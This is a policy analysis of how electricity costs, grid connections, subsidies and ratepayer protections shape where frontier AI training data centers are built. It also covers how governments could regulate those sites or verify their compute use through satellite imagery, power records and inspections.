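Data centers used 21 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2023, up from 5 percent in 2015. That growth led to the pause on new data centers around Dublin until 2028. Yet all of them together used only about 6.3 TWh in 2023, less than Epoch AI's single gigawatt site. One frontier campus could use up the spare grid capacity of a country that size.

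The Abu Dhabi campus would take a similar share. If it added a quarter to the Emirates' demand, it would account for a fifth of the new total. The Emirates can plan power plants for one known customer, while Ireland's demand came from dozens of separate projects. But the Emirates would also depend far more on that customer. If OpenAI and its partners left, the state would be stuck with several gigawatts of power plants it had built for them.

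### What separates a running site from an announcement

Chip licenses matter most for any country that needs them, because a data center is useless without chips. France, Britain, Sweden and India don't currently need licenses, but the November rule shows that this can change within days.

The next factor is how soon power is available. This explains most of the difference between Abilene and the European gigafactories, and governments can influence it.

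Capital is third, though it matters much more to some companies than to others. Google and Microsoft can pay for their own data centers, but a developer that has committed to spending more than it can afford may go where a state fund will share the cost, even if power there isn't especially cheap. The Gulf states' capital therefore attracts developers more than their natural gas does.

Security would have ranked lower before March 2026. In the Gulf it now ranks close behind capital, but in northern Europe it still has little effect on the choice of site. Political risk ranks fifth. Sweden's tax break lasted six years, about half the life of the data center in Carnegie's model, and Ireland went from welcoming data centers to turning them away. Copyright law may also make frontier training difficult in some countries, whatever power costs there.

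Electricity price ranks last, except in places like Britain, where it is several times the American level. This ranking is a judgment based on a handful of cases, and most of the projects are unfinished.

Politics in the United States could affect where frontier training takes place more than any discount abroad. Legislators in several states, including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, have proposed blocking new data centers. If opposition delayed the typical American project by a year, the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India would all be more attractive in Carnegie's model, even without lowering their prices.

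### How to tell whether price moved a training site

To show that cheap power attracted frontier training to a site, a researcher would first have to show that the site trains frontier models. Developers rarely say where they train. A technical report that named the location would settle the question, and a long period in which the site's power use rose and fell with a single large job would be good evidence.

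Evidence that cheap power attracted a project should also include a site the company rejected, with noticeably more expensive power, the same access to chips and a connection date within a month or two of the chosen site's. In Carnegie's model, a one-month difference in connection dates cancels a one-cent difference in price, so a project that saved two cents but also opened six months earlier wouldn't show that price decided the choice. The host government must not have paid for part of the chosen site or offered a tax holiday. The Abu Dhabi campus fails nearly all of these tests.

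The Nordic countries would be a good place to test whether cheap power attracts frontier training, because they have similar climates and the same access to American chips but set their own electricity taxes. If one of them cut its tax and a developer then moved a planned training site there from a neighboring country, without being offered an earlier grid connection, price would be the most likely reason.

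## Who pays for the power?

Data centers have raised electricity bills for some Americans and probably lowered them for others. From 2019 to 2024, states where electricity use grew faster generally had smaller price increases. Since then, data centers have added about a cent per kWh to the wholesale price in PJM's territory, which includes Virginia, Ohio and New Jersey. None of this evidence separates frontier training from other uses.

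### A $1 billion grid connection

A private utility earns its profit on the part of an investment that it hasn't yet recovered from customers. For a new substation or line, customers pay:

yearly charge = rate of return × unrecovered cost + depreciation

Depreciation is the part of the original cost that the utility recovers each year. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and a substation for a 1 GW data center, recovers the money evenly over 40 years and earns a 7 percent return. The first year's charge is $95 million, made up of $70 million in profit and $25 million in depreciation. The data center uses about 6 billion kWh a year, so it would cover the charge by paying 1.6 cents per kWh on top of the cost of the electricity itself.

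Suppose also that the utility's only other customers are a million households, who pay any shortfall and share any surplus.

| What the data center does | Effect on each household |
|---|---|
| Opens on time and pays 3 cents per kWh above the cost of the electricity | Saves $85 in the first year |
| Opens on time and pays 1 cent above it | Pays $35 in the first year |
| Opens two years late | Pays $188 over the two years |
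| Leaves after ten years | Pays $78 in the next year, then slightly less each year for 29 more |

When the company leaves after ten years, the utility still has $750 million to recover. Another customer may take over the connection, as at the Hawesville smelter, or the regulator may make the utility's shareholders absorb some of the loss.

A minimum charge protects households for as long as the contract lasts. A company that has to pay for 15 years whether or not it uses the power can leave after ten without costing households anything for the next five. But the utility still has $625 million to recover when the contract ends. Households would be fully protected only if the company paid that too. It could afford to, because Epoch AI's modeled site costs its owner more than $625 million a month.

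### Shared lines, private contracts and tax breaks

It is hard in practice to assign costs to particular customers. A data center often pays for its own substation but not for the larger lines and power plants the utility adds elsewhere to support it. A Harvard Law School report by Martin and Peskoe argues that utilities often classify this equipment as a reliability improvement and charge all customers for it. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy summarizes the argument in its June 2026 research review, which Google's charitable arm helped fund.

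The review also cites an estimate that customers in seven PJM states paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects to connect data centers. Utilities normally recover such spending over decades, so the amount on that year's bills was probably much smaller. Some of the lines may also serve other customers.

Special contracts, in which a utility negotiates a private rate with a data center, are even harder to check. A rate below the cost of service has the effect shown in the table's second row. Nondisclosure agreements often keep the terms from consumer advocates, so nobody outside the utilities and their regulators can say how common below-cost contracts are.

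Tax exemptions put the cost on taxpayers instead. The sales tax exemption in Epoch AI's model saves the owner about $370 million a year, or 5.2 cents for every kWh the site uses. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, losing state tax breaks costs the owner as much as an electricity price increase of 5.7 cents per kWh.

By these estimates, the tax break is worth as much as a 60 to 75 percent discount on electricity. A legislature would have trouble defending a power discount that large, but a sales tax exemption doesn't appear on anyone's electricity bill. The state loses less than the full amount if some data centers would otherwise have been built elsewhere. Data center companies also say they pay for schools and lower homeowners' property taxes. The national cost is uncertain because many of the agreements are incomplete.

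### What data centers add to PJM's capacity costs

PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. Every plant that wins receives the same price, including plants that paid off their construction costs long ago. So if data centers push up the price, customers pay more for all the capacity PJM buys, including what they would have needed anyway.

The prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

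| Year of supply (from June) | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (capped) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (capped) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (capped) |

In the latest auction, held in July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW at $325 per MW per day, which comes to $16.4 billion for the year. Each extra dollar on the daily price would have added $50 million to that total. PJM (2026) cautions that customers won't pay the whole $16.4 billion at the auction price, because some utilities own power plants or have separate contracts with them.

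Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates that the July auction would have cost 38 percent less without data centers, according to BTW Media, and that the last four auctions together would have cost $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, less.

Many of those data centers don't exist yet. The monitor attributed $6.2 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to unbuilt sites that might open in time, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that forecasts of future data centers raised the price in that auction by 61 percent, compared with 4 percent for existing and committed ones. Some of the forecast sites will probably never open, in which case customers will have paid scarcity prices for demand that never appeared.

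Utility Dive (2026) reported from the monitor's figures that data centers added $10.48 per MWh to the wholesale price of electricity through the capacity market in 2026 up to July, or 9 percent of that price. If all of this were passed on to consumers, an average American household would pay about $110 more a year.

Most of the recent increase in wholesale power costs came from costs other than capacity. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* reports that the total rose from $76.16 to $114.50 per MWh in a year. Capacity accounted for $13.22 of that increase, about a third. But the monitor's figure excludes energy prices and transmission costs, so it understates data centers' total effect if they raised those too.

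The price cap saves customers money now but may discourage companies from building new power plants. Without it, the July auction would have cost $29.7 billion, according to Utility Dive. But the auction attracted only about 525 MW of new capacity and left PJM 6.8 GW short of its reserve target. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research, a consultancy, says new plants need "significantly more" than the capped price to be worth building. If she is right, households are saving money in exchange for a higher risk of blackouts. Price isn't the only obstacle, since PJM blamed the previous auction's shortfall on supply-chain problems as well as the surge in data centers.

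### When data centers lower bills

According to the Center on Global Energy Policy, electricity prices rose less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew faster, largely because utilities there could spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales. Utilities spent most of their grid money replacing old equipment, which they would have had to do anyway. The causation may also run the other way, because cheap power attracts large customers.

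One study in the review compared what very large data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi pay with what it costs to serve them. It found that they paid at least as much as they cost to serve. In 2025, a typical 100 MW site paid $3.4 million more than that cost, or about half a cent per kWh. The study also estimated that each additional gigawatt of data centers could cut household bills by 1 to 2 percent at the Californian utility PG&E, whose grid runs at only 45 percent of capacity on average.

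These savings reach customers only if the utility passes them on. Burgess (2026) argues in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that some utilities combine updated costs with old sales figures when they ask for new rates. If costs have risen 5 percent and sales 15 percent, the average price should fall by about 9 percent. But if the utility divides the new costs by the old sales, the price rises by 5 percent.

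The favorable and unfavorable findings seem to conflict, but they mostly cover different places and years.

| Finding | Region | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth went with smaller price increases | All states | 2019–2024 | Comparison of average retail prices |
| Data centers break even or pay more than they cost | Four states | 2025–2030, partly forecast | Site's payments minus the cost of serving it |
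| Data centers account for 46% of capacity costs | PJM | Supply years 2025/26 to 2028/29 | Auction cost with and without data centers |

The period of the state comparison matters because spare capacity has since shrunk and new equipment has become more expensive. PJM's higher capacity prices took effect only in June 2025, after that period ended. Residential electricity prices rose at more than twice the rate of inflation in 2025. The Center attributes the national increase mainly to grid repairs, storm damage, fuel prices and regulation, so growing demand doesn't explain all of it.

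How a shortage of power plants affects customers' bills depends on the region. PJM is short of plants and pays all of them the market price, so the shortage raises what customers pay for existing plants too. A utility that owns its plants recovers what they cost, so a shortage doesn't automatically raise what its customers pay for existing ones.

Virginia is in both PJM and the four-state study, and much of the difference between the study's findings and the monitor's there comes from their methods. The study counts what data centers pay for their own service, while the monitor counts their effect on the market price. A data center in Virginia can pay the full cost of its service and still raise the market price for everyone else.

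Statewide averages can also hide local effects. The review cites research that found wholesale prices up to 20 percent higher near data centers than in places more than 150 miles away. Data centers may cause the difference by congesting power lines, but some of it could come from where developers choose to build.

### Promises and rules

The White House has relied mostly on voluntary promises. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, according to EPA (2026). They agreed to build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades they need. They also promised to pay for power and equipment that utilities add for them, even if the companies don't use them. The remaining commitments concern local jobs and offering backup generators to the grid in emergencies.

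On July 23, President Trump extended the pledge to more than 200 signatories. They include 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*). The government's website now lists more than 300 organizations.

The pledge isn't binding. The administration has no official tools to enforce it, according to E&E News' *What to know about Trump's AI deal*. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the governors promised to carry out the principles only "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". But state regulators and utilities set many of the rates, so their support could matter if they turn the promises into contracts.

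North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked Duke Energy, which had signed the federal data center pledge, to make its promise enforceable (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally*). In California, the industry opposes a bill to protect customers from price increases caused by data centers. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a consumer group in the state, complained that companies that signed the pledge were fighting efforts to hold them to it.

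Trump went further in an October post, saying that companies should pay a "dividend" to the communities where they build and that large new data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" (The Express Tribune, *Trump says companies should pay 'dividend' to communities*, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and lets companies buy power from others, so it contains no such mandate. The post gave no amount, eligibility rules or timetable for the dividend, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026).

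Even a small dividend could matter locally. If the owner of Epoch AI's gigawatt site paid 1 percent of the site's yearly cost to a county of 50,000 people, each resident would get about $1,700 a year. Households elsewhere on the same grid would get nothing, though they may also pay more for electricity.

State rules carry more legal force. Dozens of legislatures and utility commissions have moved to make data centers pay for the electricity, power plants and lines they need, according to Boak and Daly. Many use a large-user tariff, a public set of rates and terms that can include a minimum charge. Oregon requires utilities to charge data centers a different rate from other industries. Florida passed a law in May that Governor Ron DeSantis said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses.

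| Measure | Binding? |
|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | No |
| Trump's proposed dividend | No |
| Ratepayer protection bill in Congress | Only if it becomes law |
| Large-user tariffs | Yes, once regulators approve them |
| Oregon and Florida laws | Yes |
| New York's pause on permits for large data centers | Yes, for one year |
| Delaware's pause on connections above 25 MW | Yes, while the state writes a tariff |

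The House of Representatives passed the bill in September. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the November elections and that the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). But a national rule would make it harder for one state to undercut another.

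The pauses are less targeted than the tariffs. Delaware's pause gives regulators time to decide what data centers should pay. New York's also stops developers who would pay the full cost. Because these developers care more about time than price, the pause may be more likely than a high tariff to send them elsewhere.

### Would full-cost pricing drive data centers away?

Full-cost pricing would probably not drive many AI data centers away. Suppose the owner of Epoch AI's site had to pay the whole $95 million a year for the $1 billion connection, and also had to pay $555 per megawatt per day for capacity, the price PJM's July auction would have reached without the cap. At a peak demand of 1.14 GW, capacity would cost $96 million a year more than at the capped price.

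Together these charges would raise the site's total cost by about 2 percent. The actual increase would be smaller, because the model's power price already includes some network and capacity costs. In Carnegie's model, an increase of this size costs an owner about as much as opening three months late, so a company would do better to pay the full cost than to wait an extra year for a cheaper site.

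A state could still lose a project to a neighbor that offers a discount and an equally early connection. Large-user tariffs will help show how often that happens. If connection requests fall after a tariff takes effect, regulators should check how many of the missing projects had land, financing and a customer. Losing speculative requests would be a benefit, since the forecasts behind PJM's prices include projects that may never open. But if financed projects went to a state with similar waiting times, that would be evidence that full-cost pricing drives sites away.

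The signs so far suggest that voters won't tolerate cheap power for data centers if they can see the cost. *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI* (Worland, 2026) reports that Indiana's governor removed the head of the state's utility commission after it approved a rate increase. In Texas, the Democratic candidate for governor made data centers an issue against Greg Abbott, who had signed the pledge. Subsidies that don't show up on bills, such as tax exemptions, may last longer.

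Charging data centers the full cost might not win voters over either. Many also object to data centers' use of land and water, or fear that AI will take their jobs. The consulting firm ICF expects growing demand to raise monthly electricity bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030. Voters may blame data centers for the whole increase, even where the centers cover their own costs.

PJM's next auction is due in December 2026, according to the American Public Power Association, and it is the last of the four that the price cap covers. If governors extend the cap, they will keep bills down but may discourage companies from building the power plants that data centers need. If they let it expire while supply is this short, customers could pay billions of dollars more a year, unless data centers bring their own supply.

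## Does the location of power change who can regulate AI training?

Training a model abroad rarely frees a developer from the laws of its home country, though it makes those laws harder to enforce. Governments can also attach conditions to power or land, but so far they have mostly asked for clean energy or domestic chips. Electricity use is good evidence that a large data center exists, but it reveals little about what the chips are computing.

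### Why regulators are interested in data centers

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centers it depends on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the inputs to AI and argues that chips are the easiest to control. A data center full of chips is hard to hide, and inspectors can count the chips and look up how fast they are. Whoever holds the chips can also keep others from using them, while anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. Very few companies supply the chips. TSMC made most of the advanced ones, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for the designs.

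A government that controls chips can find out who is able to train large models and can withhold computing from developers that break its rules. Sastry and colleagues think governments need to regulate training as well as use, because a finished model is much harder to trace. A few dozen chips may be enough to run a copy of the model, and a thief could run a stolen copy.

AI data centers have become easier to spot since 2024. The 2024 paper's example of a large cluster was an Amazon system with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which needed more than 25 MW. Developers are now building campuses that need a gigawatt or more. The chip supply is still concentrated, but the US government doesn't control Huawei's chips, and a strong model may now need less computing than regulators assumed.

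### Who could regulate a model trained in Abu Dhabi?

If OpenAI trained a frontier model at Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi site it is developing with G42, several governments would have some authority over the project, each for a different reason.

| Government | Why it has authority | Strongest tool | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | The site is on its territory | Inspecting the site or cutting its power | Can't control copies of the model elsewhere |
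| United States and California, as home of the developer | OpenAI is based there | Demanding documents and fining the company | Can't inspect the site without Emirati consent |
| United States, as source of the chips | It controls exports of American chips | Refusing to allow more chips | Chips already delivered keep working |
| European Union | OpenAI sells its models there | Barring a model from the market | Little hold over a model that OpenAI doesn't offer in Europe |

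The home government's authority doesn't depend on where the electricity comes from. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, wherever the chips are. Abilene is in Texas and xAI's site is in Tennessee, so the law has had to cover training outside the state from the start. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

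Enforcement is harder at a distance. A Californian official could question OpenAI's managers in San Francisco, but couldn't visit the Abu Dhabi site to check their answers. G42's local staff probably wouldn't have the protection that California gives to a developer's own employees who report dangers.

Location also affects the risk that a model will be stolen. IFP argues that thieves are less likely to succeed at an American site, because US intelligence agencies have more resources than their counterparts elsewhere and can respond to attacks within the US. A thief who copies a model avoids nearly all the cost of training it, and the developer's home country can't undo the theft by fining the developer.

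The United States would have much less authority if G42 trained its own model outside the country. American laws on AI developers wouldn't apply to an Emirati company, so the United States would have to rely on its control of the chips. It has demanded that G42 "become" an American company by April 2027 if it wants to keep its exemption from chip licensing. If G42 does, it might have to follow American AI laws as well.

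### Has anyone moved a training site to avoid AI rules?

There is no documented case of a developer moving a frontier training site to avoid AI rules. The rules so far have been too mild to make moving worthwhile. Fines under California's law go up to $1 million per violation, while a finished 1 GW site that stands idle costs its owner about $22 million a day. One day of delay to avoid the law would therefore cost a developer more than the maximum fines for 20 violations.

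An American company that goes abroad may also face more regulation. It must still follow American law, and it also comes under the host country's rules and export controls. IFP warns companies of this risk, noting that the United States extended its chip controls to another 43 countries in 2023, many in the Middle East.

Location can matter when a law applies to the act of training, as copyright law can. Stability AI, which makes image models, is based in London, but in 2025 Getty Images dropped part of its British lawsuit against the company because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. Nothing suggests that Stability AI chose its training site to avoid British copyright law.

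Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries come closer to deliberately avoiding regulation, but they are trying to get around export controls on chips, not rules about training.

Stricter rules could give developers a reason to move. If a country made them wait six months for approval before each large training run, and the rule applied only to data centers on its territory, the delay at a 1 GW site could cost $720 million even if the owner found other work for the chips. A foreign site that could get a power connection just as early would then look attractive. Lawmakers can avoid most of this incentive to move by applying the rule to the developer instead of the data center.

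To show that a developer moved to avoid regulation, a researcher would need to find a case where the developer gave up a site with available power and chips for one with similar costs and looser AI rules. Internal documents showing the reason for the move would be even stronger evidence.

### Conditions in exchange for power

Governments already attach conditions to electricity. The reported Chinese discounts go only to data centers with Chinese chips, and new sites at China's computing hubs must get most of their electricity from renewable sources. A regulator could similarly require developers applying for a grid connection to name the tenant, give the number of chips and say whether anyone plans to train a model above a certain size. Developers often apply years before a site opens, so the regulator would have plenty of notice.

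The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed Special Compute Zones, which would offer companies faster permits and help with power plants if they committed to protecting their models from foreign governments. Companies could build AI clusters of at least 5 GW in these zones, on federal land or near existing nuclear plants and retiring coal plants.

A developer that spends time and money on defenses against Chinese state hackers may fall behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to spend too little on them. The proposal addresses this by letting only companies with good security use the zones, so the more secure companies would also get power sooner.

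President Biden tried a weaker version in January 2025, with an order that opened federal land to AI data centers and set some security requirements for the companies. IFP thought the requirements were too weak to stop the theft of important models. It also objected that the order allowed only clean energy, which ruled out gas turbines. President Trump revoked the order that July and issued a new one to speed up permitting.

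A faster power connection can be worth enough to a company that it would accept strict security requirements to get one. For Epoch AI's modeled 1 GW site, connecting six months sooner is worth about $720 million if the chips could have run elsewhere in the meantime, and nearly $4 billion if everything would have stood idle. Spread over five years, that is 2 to 9 percent of the site's yearly cost. The company would gain from the exchange if the security requirements cost less than that.

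The government has less bargaining power once the site has electricity. It could threaten to withdraw a discount, but two cents per kWh saves the modeled site only about $142 million a year, and a company would give that up to avoid a more expensive requirement. Disconnecting the site would hurt the company far more, so a regulator would probably hesitate to do it over a missing report. A lease on public land with graduated fines and regular inspections would be more practical than either threat.

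The company that signs the power contract may also have no control over the AI. Anthropic is renting its Kentucky site from TeraWulf, a former Bitcoin miner that arranges the electricity. Unless the conditions also bind tenants, a regulator could get commitments from the landlord but none from the company training the model.

Some data centers would avoid conditions on power. Those that generate their own may not need a grid connection, though they usually need permits for their turbines, and others are already connected. States that compete for data centers could also offer the same power with fewer conditions, and FERC has declined to take control of connections away from the states. Conditions on power would therefore work best as an addition to laws that apply to every large developer.

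### What outsiders can learn about a gigawatt site

Governments in an international agreement on AI would need ways to verify that the others are complying. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, examined ten methods for detecting unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. Evidence about power is much better at revealing the data centers than the training runs, which could take place in an authorized data center.

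Epoch AI's record of the VNET site in Ulanqab shows that a few satellite images can help track a data center's construction and estimate its computing capacity. Workers began clearing the land in late March 2024. An image from February 2025 showed five buildings under construction, with cooling equipment in place but no finished roofs. Epoch AI estimated the site's power from the cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. It then estimated the computing capacity from that power and the likely chip type.

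Several steps in that estimate are assumptions. Epoch AI saw that the first building's structure was complete in April 2025 and assumed it started operating in July, allowing three months to install the equipment. No image shows the chips or who owns them. If they were Blackwell chips instead of Huawei's, the site would have about 2.5 times as much computing capacity.

Other records fill some of the gaps.

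| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat and the pace of construction | Who uses the chips and what they compute |
| Permits and grid applications | Planned power, expected dates and the applicant's name | Whether the site will open, or who the tenants will be |
| Electricity records | How much power the site draws, and when | Which models the power was used for |
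| Inspections with access to chip records | The number of chips and the jobs they ran | Anything at a site the inspectors don't know about |

The first kind of evidence can be gathered without the host country's permission. Permits are useful where governments publish them, but many permit applications never lead to a data center. Electricity records usually belong to the utility, so another government would need permission or spies to see them. Economists have a similar problem with Chinese growth figures, and some have checked them against the country's energy use.

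A meter reading can be turned into a rough estimate of computation:

calculations = energy used × calculations per kWh at full speed × share of full speed achieved

A Blackwell rack can do about 5 × 10¹⁸ calculations per kWh at full speed. If the chips average 40 percent of that speed, a rough assumption for training, 50 million kWh would be enough for 10²⁶ calculations. If the chips are instead only as efficient as Huawei's and average 20 percent of full speed, the same amount of electricity would be enough for 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as many. Wasil and colleagues expect such estimates to reveal only large violations for now.

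Even a perfect estimate of the total number of calculations wouldn't show what they were for. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would use less than 1 percent of the modeled 1 GW site's yearly electricity, so nobody could tell from the yearly bill whether the run had happened. Readings taken many times a second would help, because chips in a training run tend to pause together, which makes the site's power use swing. But batteries that protect the grid from these swings also make them harder to see from outside.

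Inspectors could learn more with power meters inside the data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the developer declares its computing jobs and inspectors rerun parts of them on separate, trusted machines. The inspectors then estimate how much power all the declared jobs should have used and compare the estimate with the meter reading. A large difference would suggest that the chips had also done undeclared work.

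They propose this method as one of six layers of verification. The others are security features in the chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start with little preparation, but governments could probably get around the technical layers until researchers develop and test them much further.

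Inspectors could use satellite images and power records to choose which data centers to visit, as long as governments agreed to let them in. In arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what countries say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

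### When a strong model needs less power

The size of a training site has become a weaker guide to the capabilities of the models trained there. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on December 4 that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and some of these set new performance records.

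The table below shows how little power a run of that size needs, assuming Blackwell racks that average 40 percent of full speed. The power figures exclude cooling.

| Calculations in the training run | Power for a 100-day run | Time on a site with 1 GW of computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2 MW | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 21 MW | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ | 210 MW | 3 weeks |

With chips as efficient as Huawei's, the power figures would be about 2.5 times as high. Even with those chips, the first building at the VNET site, which has 38 MW of computing equipment, could complete 10²⁶ calculations in about 140 days at the same share of full speed. Many ordinary data centers are that large, and an agreement that covered only gigawatt sites would miss them. IFP's threshold of 5 GW is more than 200 times the power in the middle row.

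The figures also create a problem for laws based on the computation used in training. A developer whose models were all trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations would fall outside California's law, even if those models were among the best in the world. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold and presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations pose a systemic risk.

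American politicians are now arguing about the lower figure. In November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs because it would burden small developers. He said it was about 100 times too low to match the leading models, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts at roughly 10²⁷. If Kaplan's figures are typical, many of the best models are less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The largest may well be closer to 10²⁷.

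A day after Kaplan's article, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news very bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Some of these plans would let developers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption fails if much smaller clusters are enough. Another user replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's more powerful Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and that newer methods could reduce this to about 10²⁶.

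If that guess is right, a limit on computing would become less effective quickly, but not all at once. An agreement might aim to keep anyone from building a model as capable as Fable. One threefold improvement in algorithms would reduce the power needed to train such a model in 100 days from about 63 MW to 21 MW, and a second would reduce it to 7 MW. After each improvement, inspectors would have to watch more sites, including smaller ones. An agreement that only aimed to slow the leading companies would stay effective longer, because those companies can combine better algorithms with more computing, so limiting their computing would still slow them.

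Some algorithms also help large developers more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs but help more as runs grow. In a made-up example, a method that saves about 10 percent of the computing in a small run makes a large run four times as efficient. A developer with a small cluster therefore wouldn't get the full benefit of every advance at the frontier.

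Large sites matter for research as well as for the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how people, AI systems and computing together produce better software:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

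In this model, halving a company's research compute without changing its labor slows its progress by about 27 percent. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favors rules on research compute. The exponents are uncertain, but the argument gives regulators a reason to care about a developer's total computing capacity even when a single training run uses little of it. Power use can help them estimate that total if they know which sites the developer uses and how much of the computing there serves customers.

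Only the developers know how they divide their compute among different uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this breakdown, along with how much of a company's AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the systems. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. If other developers did the same, a regulator could compare their reports with the power their data centers draw. A company that reported far less computing than its sites could support would have to explain the difference.

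## Can governments agree to limit power subsidies?

Governments could save money by agreeing to limit power subsidies for AI data centers, but no such agreement covers the main competitors. The World Trade Organization restricts subsidies for goods, but computing is mostly a service. The European Union can stop its members from giving a data center unfairly cheap power, though it can do little about offers from Texas or Abu Dhabi.

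### Two countries bid for two data centers

Suppose countries A and B are competing for two new 1 GW data centers like the one in Epoch AI's cost model. The company building one would save $100 million a year by choosing A, and the company building the other would save the same amount by choosing B. Each government can offer half-price electricity, worth about $300 million a year per site, to any data center of this size. Suppose also that a site is worth $800 million a year to the country that hosts it. The table shows what each country gains in a year after paying for its discounts.

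| | B offers no discount | B offers half price |
|---|---|---|
| A offers no discount | Each gains $800 million | A gains nothing, B gains $1 billion |
| A offers half price | A gains $1 billion, B gains nothing | Each gains $500 million |

If neither country offers a discount, each hosts one site. If only A offers a discount, the second company moves there as well, because the discount is worth more to it than the $100 million it gives up. B can win its site back by matching the offer. Both companies then build where they would have built anyway, and each government pays $300 million a year for nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country is better off offering the discount whatever the other does, yet both would gain from a deal to offer none.

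The temptation to bid first depends on how much a site is worth to its host. A has to give the discount to both companies, so it spends $600 million a year to win the second site. If a site is worth less than $600 million a year, A gains nothing by bidding first, and a simple promise between the two governments might hold. If a site is worth less than $300 million a year, neither should offer half-price power. In Epoch AI's model, the owner pays only $143 million a year in taxes and $40 million for labor. Construction work and taxes on profits could add to that, and a government that offers half-price power probably also values the site for security or prestige.

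Secret contracts make the problem worse because they can let A offer the discount to the second company alone. A then pays only $300 million to win that site, so poaching is worthwhile far more often. Requiring discounts to be public and open to every similar customer would reduce the incentive to poach, even without a cap.

Some power discounts are too small to change where companies build. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, half-price power is worth about as much as opening a data center four months sooner. If one country can connect a site a year sooner than another, it has no reason to match the other's discount.

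The case for restraint is weaker when a subsidy pays for new power supply. At the rate Epoch AI uses for buildings, $300 million a year pays for about $2.3 billion of construction. At roughly $1 billion per gigawatt, that buys 2.3 GW of solar panels, which in a sunny place would generate about 70 percent of the electricity one of these sites uses. If nobody else would have built the panels, the subsidy allows an extra data center instead of moving one. But AI companies can usually afford new power plants themselves.

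The example also assumes that the countries want the same projects. The United States and China mostly don't, so Washington would gain little from a Chinese promise to end the discounts. France, Finland and the Emirates are much more like countries A and B.

### The WTO's three tests and Korean steel

Under the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, the first element of a subsidy is a financial contribution from a government or public body. This can be a grant, a loan, a tax the government chooses not to collect, or goods and services "other than general infrastructure". Electricity from a state-owned utility can count as such a contribution.

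The second test is benefit. The contribution must make the recipient "better off", in the words of *4.12 Subsidies (excluding export subsidies)*, an entry in ASEAN's trade database. Benefit is measured against market conditions in the same country, so power that is cheap because of a nearby dam isn't automatically a subsidy. The third test is specificity. The rules apply only if the help goes to particular companies, industries or regions, in law or in practice.

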